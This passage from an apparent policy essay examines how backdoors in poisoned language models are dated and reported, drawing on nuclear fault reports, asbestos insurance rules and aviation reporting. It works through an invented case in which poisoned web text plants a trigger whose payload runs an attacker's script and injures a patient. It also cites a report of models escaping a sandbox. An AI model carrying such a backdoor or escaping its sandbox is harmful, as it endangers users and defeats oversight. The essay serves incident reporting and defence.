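Both first reports came exactly 60 days after TVA reached its conclusion. But at Unit 3, engineers had seen the pump's flow swing wildly in February 2007 and again in August 2009, and both times they decided the pump could do its job. Routine tests couldn't reveal the fault because the pump only moved water to and from a storage tank during them, and the swings appeared only when it fed a pressurised reactor. TVA changed its mind after questions from the NRC. If the 60 days had run from the first sign, the Unit 3 report would have been due in April 2007.

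The Unit 3 pump had also been needed twice, and it delivered enough water on average despite the swings. Both cases were reportable, though in backdoor terms the Unit 3 fault was activated without causing harm and the emergency function at Unit 1 was never called on.

To date the Unit 1 failure, TVA looked for the time when the loop could no longer do its job. It didn't use 1968, although the threads had been bad since then. A backdoor register that followed this practice would date a case from when the backdoor first worked. In some of Hu and colleagues' models, that was during clean fine-tuning, well after training on the poisoned data.

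The report form has boxes for the event date and the report date but not for the discovery date, which appears only in the narrative. A reader comparing the two cases by event date alone would think that TVA had found the valve problem immediately. A form for reporting backdoors would need a separate field for the discovery date.

### Which policy year pays

For much of the twentieth century, a typical American liability policy covered bodily injury that happened during the policy period, even if the victim sued many years later. This rule works well for an injury with a clear date, such as a fall on a staircase. But a worker exposed to asbestos breathes in fibres for years, the fibres stay in the lungs, and a disease may appear decades later. The manufacturer may have changed insurers several times by then.

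Suppose a worker breathes asbestos dust from 1960 to 1965. Medical evidence shows that the worker's lungs began to scar in 1970 and continued scarring until doctors diagnosed the disease in 1982. The manufacturer bought insurance from company A in the 1960s, B in the 1970s and C in the 1980s. Courts call the event that makes a policy apply its trigger, a term unrelated to a backdoor's trigger.

| Rule | Policies that must respond | Insurers | Closest date for a backdoor |
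|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1960–65 | A | Insertion |
| Injury in fact | 1970–82 | B and C | Activation that causes harm |
| Manifestation | 1982 | C | Discovery |
| Continuous trigger | 1960–82 | A, B and C | Every date from insertion to discovery |

Which event belongs in the injury-in-fact row depends on what counts as an injury. Someone who considers a corrupted model already damaged property would put insertion there.

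In 1980 a federal appeals court chose the exposure rule in *Insurance Company of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations*, relying on medical evidence that asbestos fibres begin to damage tissue soon after a worker inhales them. The rule's weakness is that insurers who sold policies after the exposure ended pay nothing, even though the disease was still developing while their policies were in force.

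An advantage of the manifestation rule is that medical records usually show when an illness appeared. But once diagnoses accumulate, insurers can foresee more claims and exclude asbestos from new policies. A manufacturer that had paid premiums for 30 years could then have no cover in the year its workers' or customers' illnesses appeared.

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, gave this objection great weight in *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981). Keene had made insulation containing asbestos and faced thousands of lawsuits. The court held that every policy in force from first exposure to manifestation of the disease had to cover the claims. That included policies from the period of "exposure in residence", the court's term for the years when the fibres were in the lungs and nobody yet knew of a disease.

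Keene could choose any one of those policies for each injury. The chosen insurer owed the whole claim, up to the policy's limit, and could seek contributions from the other insurers. In the example, the manufacturer could send the entire bill to company A. Judge Patricia Wald agreed only in part, and thought Keene should bear a share for any years it was uninsured.

The New Jersey Supreme Court took up that concern in *Owens-Illinois v. United Insurance Company* (1994). It kept the continuous trigger but replaced the free choice of policy with a division of the cost. If insurer $i$ covered $n_i$ of the years and its policies had an annual limit of $L_i$, its share is:

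$$\text{share}_i = \frac{n_i L_i}{\sum_j n_j L_j}$$

If three insurers with equal limits share a $230,000 claim, A pays $100,000 for its ten years of cover, B pays the same for its ten, and C pays $30,000 for its three. If C's limits were ten times as high as the others', C would pay $138,000 and A and B would pay $46,000 each. A manufacturer that chose to go uninsured when cover was available pays the share for those years itself.

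The continuous trigger became influential partly for practical reasons, although injury in fact is arguably closest to the wording of the policies. Proving when scarring began in one worker's lungs takes expert witnesses, and asbestos companies faced tens of thousands of claimants. The continuous trigger avoids most of that work and makes more policies available to pay the victims. American courts still disagree about it, especially about how to divide the cost.

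From the mid-1980s, many insurers responded by offering "claims-made" policies, which cover claims made during the policy period but often exclude harm that occurred before a stated "retroactive date". The date of the claim determines which year's policy applies, but the date of the harm can still rule out cover. If a customer claimed for a theft through a backdoor, the policy in force at the time could apply, yet the insurer could refuse to pay because the theft happened before the retroactive date.

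### Where the comparisons fail

How long a valve stays broken is a fair measure of the risk, because nobody chooses when an emergency will require it. If such an emergency happens once in 1,000 years, the chance of one during a particular 589-day period is about 0.16%, whether or not the valve works. But an attacker can wait for the day when a backdoor will do the most damage, so a backdoor that exists for a week may be more dangerous than one that exists for years.

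An attacker can also react to a report. News of a defective valve lets other plants inspect theirs, as TVA did with the five similar valves at Browns Ferry, without making an emergency more likely. But news of a backdoor may prompt the attacker to use it before everyone has withdrawn the model, which is a reason to warn users before publishing anything.

Nuclear regulation treats deliberate acts separately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cyber security event notifications*, a plant has one hour, instead of 60 days, to notify the NRC after discovering a cyberattack that has harmed safety, security or emergency functions. According to the NRC, attempted sabotage can be reportable even when it has no consequences for the plant. These rules are a better model for a deliberately planted backdoor than the 60-day report.

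Plant operators also have a written standard for each safety system, so they can usually tell whether it was able to do its job. There is no comparable list of everything a language model must never do. TVA ended its fault by repairing the valve, but repairing a backdoored model doesn't fix the copies others have already downloaded.

The court in *Keene* could count the years before the disease appeared because asbestos keeps injuring the lungs during that time. A dormant backdoor doesn't get worse, since the model's weights stay the same throughout the latent period. The main argument for including those years therefore doesn't apply to backdoors, unless having a corrupted model is itself a continuing injury.

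Insurance trigger rules also apply only when someone has suffered a loss. If an auditor removes a backdoor before that happens, there is no injury claim to assign to a policy year and no reason to choose between the rules. When there is a claim, the court decides who pays for harm that has already happened, often many years earlier, so its choice of year does not serve as a warning. A continuous trigger is useful for deciding who pays because it brings in more insurers. In an incident register, the same rule would list one compromise under every year from insertion to discovery, and anyone adding up the yearly totals would count it several times.

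## One poisoned model under each dating rule

The case in this section is invented. An attacker posts poisoned text on several websites on 12 January 2026. A developer's crawler collects it on 3 March. The developer finishes training a model on 20 June and releases it on 15 July. On 2 November a routine audit raises an alarm. The auditors confirm the backdoor on 16 November, after the model has repeatedly produced the payload with the trigger and never without it.

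The payload is a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The developer is subject to California's SB 53, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and sells the model inside a software product that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act. The attacker never had access to the stored weights.

### Four versions of the case

If the developer's filter catches the text on 3 March, the model never acquires a backdoor. There is no insertion or activation to date, and the developer has discovered only an attempt. The OECD would call the attempt a hazard, and the AI Incident Database would call it an issue at most. If the text had already reached a stored dataset, the attempt would count as one security incident under NIST's usual definition. Either way, no duty to report arises.

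If the text gets past the filter but the trigger never appears in real use, the best insertion date is 20 June, because no poisoned model existed before then. When the alarm sounds, the backdoor has been latent for 135 days, or 294 days from the planting of the text. It counts as one hazard and one security incident, but not as an AI incident under definitions that require harm. California requires no report because nobody is hurt. The Cyber Resilience Act might require one, since the backdoor could put malicious code on a user's machine. If it does, the first warning is due on 17 November and the fuller report on 19 November.

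In another version, the trigger appears on 9 September and a customer's computer runs the script. The developer finds this in its logs on 25 November and sees no sign that the script did anything. Activation now comes before discovery, so the latent period is 81 days. The OECD would still class the case as a hazard, but an editor of the AI Incident Database could treat the attacker's command as unauthorised control and record an incident dated 9 September. Under NIST's definition, there might be a second security incident, on the customer's computer. California still requires no report, but the backdoor now looks like an actively exploited vulnerability, so a separate EU warning could be due by 26 November.

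If the script had deleted the customer's files, the deletion could be a critical safety incident under California's whistleblower rules but not under the developer's reporting duty. The reporting clause on altered weights requires death or bodily injury, but the whistleblower provision, *Labor Code section 1107*, uses the same term for cases with "damage to, or loss of, property".

Finally, suppose the script changes the settings of a hospital's infusion pump on 9 September and injures a patient. This is one AI incident, dated 9 September, and a well-kept register would link it to a hazard record dated 20 June. The hospital knows about the injury immediately, but the developer learns of its model's part only on 25 November. Victims sometimes find out first. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped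 the July 2026 break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

The developer's California report would be due by 10 December if poisoning counts as an unauthorised modification of the weights. If other patients are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to report. Under the Code of Practice, the deadline is also 10 December for serious harm to health, or 30 November if the attack on the pump counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. A minor injury would be enough for California's clause but not for the EU's health category.

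New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not apply to any version. Under its wording, as the insurance publisher IRMI gives it, 72 hours from 25 November would have ended on 28 November.

| Version | Insertion | Discovery | Activation | AI incidents | California report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes the poison | None | 3 March, of an attempt | None | 0 | No duty |
| Trigger never appears | 20 June | 2 or 16 November | None | 0 | No duty |
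| Payload runs without known harm | 20 June | 2 or 16 November | 9 September | 0 or 1 | No duty |
| Payload injures a patient | 20 June | 2 or 16 November for the backdoor, 25 November for its role in the injury | 9 September | 1 | Arguably due 10 December |

### Fifteen days from each date

A law could make the backdoor itself reportable, which California's does not, and keep California's 15-day limit. The deadline would then depend only on which event starts the 15 days.

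| Clock starts | Deadline | What the developer knows on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Planting, 12 January | 27 January | Nothing, and it hasn't collected the text yet |
| Collection, 3 March | 18 March | Nothing |
| End of training, 20 June | 5 July | Nothing, and it hasn't released the model |
| Activation, 9 September | 24 September | Nothing |
| Alarm, 2 November | 17 November | It confirmed the backdoor the day before |
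| Confirmation, 16 November | 1 December | It has confirmed the backdoor and searched its logs |

If the clock started when the poison was planted, the deadline would pass 35 days before the poison reached the developer. Even the latest insertion date puts the deadline 120 days before the alarm. Starting the clock at the alarm works here only because the auditors confirmed the backdoor in 14 days, before the deadline. If they had needed 20 days, the developer would have had to report what was still probably a false alarm.

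Under California's actual law, a developer whose backdoor never activated owes no report, so it misses no deadline by staying silent on 1 December. In the version with the injured patient, if the law applies, a report on 15 December would be five days late. The state's Office of Emergency Services would have received nothing by 10 December in either case, so it couldn't tell the two apart.

### What each clock encourages

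An insertion clock punishes everyone who reports. Any developer that finds a backdoor is already late, so its report is also a confession.

US aviation had a similar problem with a deadline that ran from the event. Pilots can avoid a penalty for some violations if they promptly report what happened to a programme run by NASA. They once had ten days from the incident, so a pilot who first heard of a problem in a later phone call could already be too late, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Many officials accepted such reports anyway. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then changed the rule so that the ten days could also start when the pilot learned of the violation or should have learned of it, according to the law firm Shackelford's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*.

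An activation clock has the same fault, since its deadline of 24 September falls 39 days before the alarm. Lawmakers could instead start the clock when the developer learns of the activation. It would then start on 25 November, when the model had been in public use for 133 days. If the trigger never appeared, the clock would never start, even though every user would still be running a model with a backdoor.

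A developer can always meet a discovery clock, but it also has some control over when the clock starts. It may prefer not to look. Let $p$ be the chance that the model has a backdoor, $a$ the cost of an audit, and $R$ the cost of dealing with a backdoor that the audit finds. Let $q$ be the chance that an undiscovered backdoor later causes harm that someone traces to the developer, and $L$ the developer's loss if that happens. If the audit finds every backdoor, a developer that considers only its own costs will audit when:

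$$a + pR < pqL$$

In an invented example, $p$ = 1%, $q$ = 10%, $a$ = \$30,000, $R$ = \$3 million and $L$ = \$50 million. Auditing costs \$60,000 on average and not auditing costs \$50,000, so the developer does not audit. A further penalty of \$1 million after a traced harm adds only \$1,000 to the expected cost of not auditing, but a \$20,000 fine for skipping the audit would change the decision if regulators always imposed it. A large penalty that rarely applies can therefore have less effect than a small one that always applies. Protection for early reporters would also change the decision if it cut $R$ to \$1 million.

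Arnold and Llerena also argue that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly.

A developer can also delay confirmation. If the auditors finish on 16 December instead of 16 November, a clock that starts at confirmation runs until 31 December. Evidence may also be lost during the delay. If the developer keeps logs for 90 days, the entry for 9 September disappears on 8 December. Auditors who check the logs after that would find a backdoor with no known activation, and might never connect it to the injured patient.

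The wording of a law affects how much room there is to delay a report. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts New York's reasonable-belief standard with California's, which it describes as requiring a report only when an incident had "definitively taken place". Under that reading of California's law, each unanswered question about the cause of the patient's injury is a reason to wait.

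Companies in other industries have exploited such gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, describes car manufacturers that used vague rules to avoid giving the US road safety regulator documents about defects. One manufacturer denied that the problems concerned safety and later recalled vehicles for the same problems. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

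### Duties to look

A duty to audit is the most direct remedy for deliberate ignorance. A law could require a backdoor scan before release and another every three months, with minimum standards for both. Regulators could then punish a missed audit without proving what it would have found. In the invented case, a scan on 15 July might have caught the backdoor 110 days before the alarm.

Lawmakers could also start the clock when a company should have known of a backdoor, a standard lawyers call constructive knowledge. If the developer skipped a scan due on 15 July, its 15 days would run from that date and end on 30 July. Similarly, when a test is overdue, US nuclear guidelines treat a fault as having begun on the day the test was due.

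It is easier to establish whether the skipped scan would have worked for a model than for most machines, because the developer can run the scanner that was available in July on the file it released in July. The result is only a guide, since scanners miss some backdoors and most alarms in routine scans are false. It would be unfair to treat a developer as if it had known about a backdoor that no reasonable audit would have found.

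Constructive knowledge also has a different effect when reporting is compulsory. The new aviation wording mostly gave honest pilots more time to claim a benefit, but in an AI law with penalties, constructive knowledge would mostly bring deadlines forward, and companies would dispute what a careful developer would have noticed. A fixed audit schedule leaves less to dispute, so constructive knowledge seems better suited to cases where a company skipped an audit or ignored its result.

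An audit duty wouldn't help much if the first evidence came from outside the company. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. The hospital would probably call the company that sold it the pump. To address this, the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to make it easier for users and companies that build on their models to report problems directly. A complaint that reached the developer in September would also make it harder for the developer to argue in November that it couldn't have known.

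### Protection for early reporters

Fear of punishment is a common reason for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer records. With a poisoned model, the 2 November alarm might go unrecorded until the developer's lawyers have discussed it.

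The best-known system with such protection is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes identifying details and, since it doesn't regulate airlines, has no power to punish anyone. In its current circular, the FAA (2021) promises not to use the reports in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. But it can still act on a violation if it learns of it from another source.

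A railway version of the system, also run by NASA, was much less successful. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join a voluntary system more readily, since the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions also help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

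The EU offers a weaker assurance. The Commission's draft template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), states that submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. The Commission also says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, although the law firm act legal notes that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. Neither statement would stop the injured patient from using the report in court.

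Full immunity would go too far, because a developer that learned of the injury on 25 November could escape responsibility by filing a form the next day. A narrower rule could protect a developer from penalties based on its own prompt report of a dormant backdoor, but still allow claims for actual harm. This would fit what Wei and Heim describe as a consensus that organisations shouldn't be punished for reporting their own near misses.

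### A short notice and the risk of too many

A developer can send a first notice before it knows everything. Wei and Heim suggest that phased reporting may suit severe AI incidents, with an early report that the company can later amend. The Commission's template has boxes for initial and follow-up reports, and a final report can conclude that the incident was not reportable, so a company can correct a false alarm and close the incident. Act legal notes that the separate template for general-purpose models lacks a clear field for the report's status, which is strange given that the deadlines come in stages.

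In the invented case, a useful rule might require a notice within 72 hours of confirmation, by 19 November. The notice would name the model, describe the payload in general terms, give the dates known so far and say whether the developer knew of any activation. On 25 November, the developer would add the activation on 9 September. If it also learned of the injury, the existing file would become a serious incident report, subject to the deadlines for such reports. Sidhu and colleagues propose giving the first report an identifier that later reports can cite, which would keep officials from counting these updates as separate cases.

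The rule could instead require notice at the first alarm, but officials would receive far more false reports. In the earlier example of a library with 100,000 models, officials would read about 12 notices per real backdoor if every first alarm required one, and little more than one if developers waited for the second test. Waiting would miss nine real cases and, in the invented case, delay the notice by two weeks. That seems acceptable for compulsory reports, provided that the developer must investigate alarms promptly.

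Reporting only harmful events would lose much more, including most of the events people could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

In the version where the filter works, the developer has the poisoned text on 3 March and could report a near miss. If a second developer had collected the same text and planned to finish training on 20 June, that report would give it 109 days to remove the poison. No law requires the report, because nothing has happened to anyone. It could still be the most useful report in the case, since every later warning comes after the second developer has released its model.

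This comparison has limits. Most near misses in hospitals are accidents, while an attacker chooses when and how often to plant poison, so the ratios may not carry over. Wei and Heim also leave security incidents out of their main analysis and warn that sharing vulnerability details carries risks. A developer that reported every suspicious web page would overwhelm officials with rejected text. A sensible threshold for reporting filtered poison would be evidence of a coordinated attempt that could reach other developers.

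Even well-chosen reports can become a burden if too many authorities ask for them. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, across 22 US federal agencies. By contrast, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

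Periodic reports can also reduce the load. New York will require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A quarterly report would suit poisoned data that was filtered out and alarms that were rejected, but it would be too slow for the backdoor confirmed on 16 November, which users might need to know about the same week.

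### Several dates in one record

Much of the disagreement about dating a backdoor comes from using one date for too many purposes. A register could instead record each date separately and state what it is for. The record for the version with the injured patient might look like this, using the labels "known", "estimated" and "unknown" that Sidhu and colleagues propose.

| Event | Date | Certainty | Purpose |
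|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | 12 January | Estimated | Tracking attacks and warning others who collected the text |
| End of training | 20 June | Known | Identifying affected versions and counting compromised models |
| Release | 15 July | Known | Finding users who were exposed |
| First known activation and harm | 9 September | Known | Counting AI incidents and dealing with claims |
| First alarm | 2 November | Known | Checking whether the developer investigated promptly |
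| Confirmation | 16 November | Known | Starting a clock for the backdoor, if a law creates one |
| Link to the injury | 25 November | Known | Starting the clock under current AI laws |

"First known activation" is a more accurate label than "first activation" because the logs may be incomplete. In the version where the trigger never appears, the entry should be "none known", along with the period the logs cover.

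The Commission's template already asks for the date of the incident, the date of its detection, the date when the manufacturer became aware that the incident was reportable, and the date of submission. In this case the detection date could be 2 November, if the reporter means detection of the backdoor, or 25 November, if the reporter means detection of the injury. The template has no separate field for insertion, so the developer would have to put 20 June in the free-text description.

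The extra work is small because a proper investigation has to establish most of these dates anyway, and it lets people check one date against another. An official could see that the developer took 14 days to confirm the alarm, and ask questions if another company took 140. Researchers could calculate the latent period without guessing which date a record used. Correcting the activation date wouldn't change when a deadline began.

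But recording several dates doesn't settle whether a backdoor is reportable. If the backdoor never activates, California requires no report, however complete the record is. Lawmakers also have to choose one event to start each reporting deadline, or companies will choose the most convenient. Annual totals need a single date too, although a register could publish one table of compromised models by insertion date and another of AI incidents by date of harm.

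A register would still need rules for counting incidents. If the script ran at ten customers, an editor with seven dates in a record wouldn't know whether to create one incident or ten. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial companies to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. Under a rule like that, the ten events would go into one report with ten activation dates, and a register could still count the injured people separately.

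The most serious objection is that the dates could be used against the company that records them. The interval between the alarm and the confirmation helps a regulator, but it equally helps a lawyer who wants to show that the developer was slow, so a developer might choose not to record alarms. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible, because the two aims often require opposite designs. A workable compromise would be to require the confirmation and harm dates in the report to the regulator, and to send the early alarms and filtered poison to a separate body that can't impose penalties. The regulator could still demand the alarm date if somebody was hurt.
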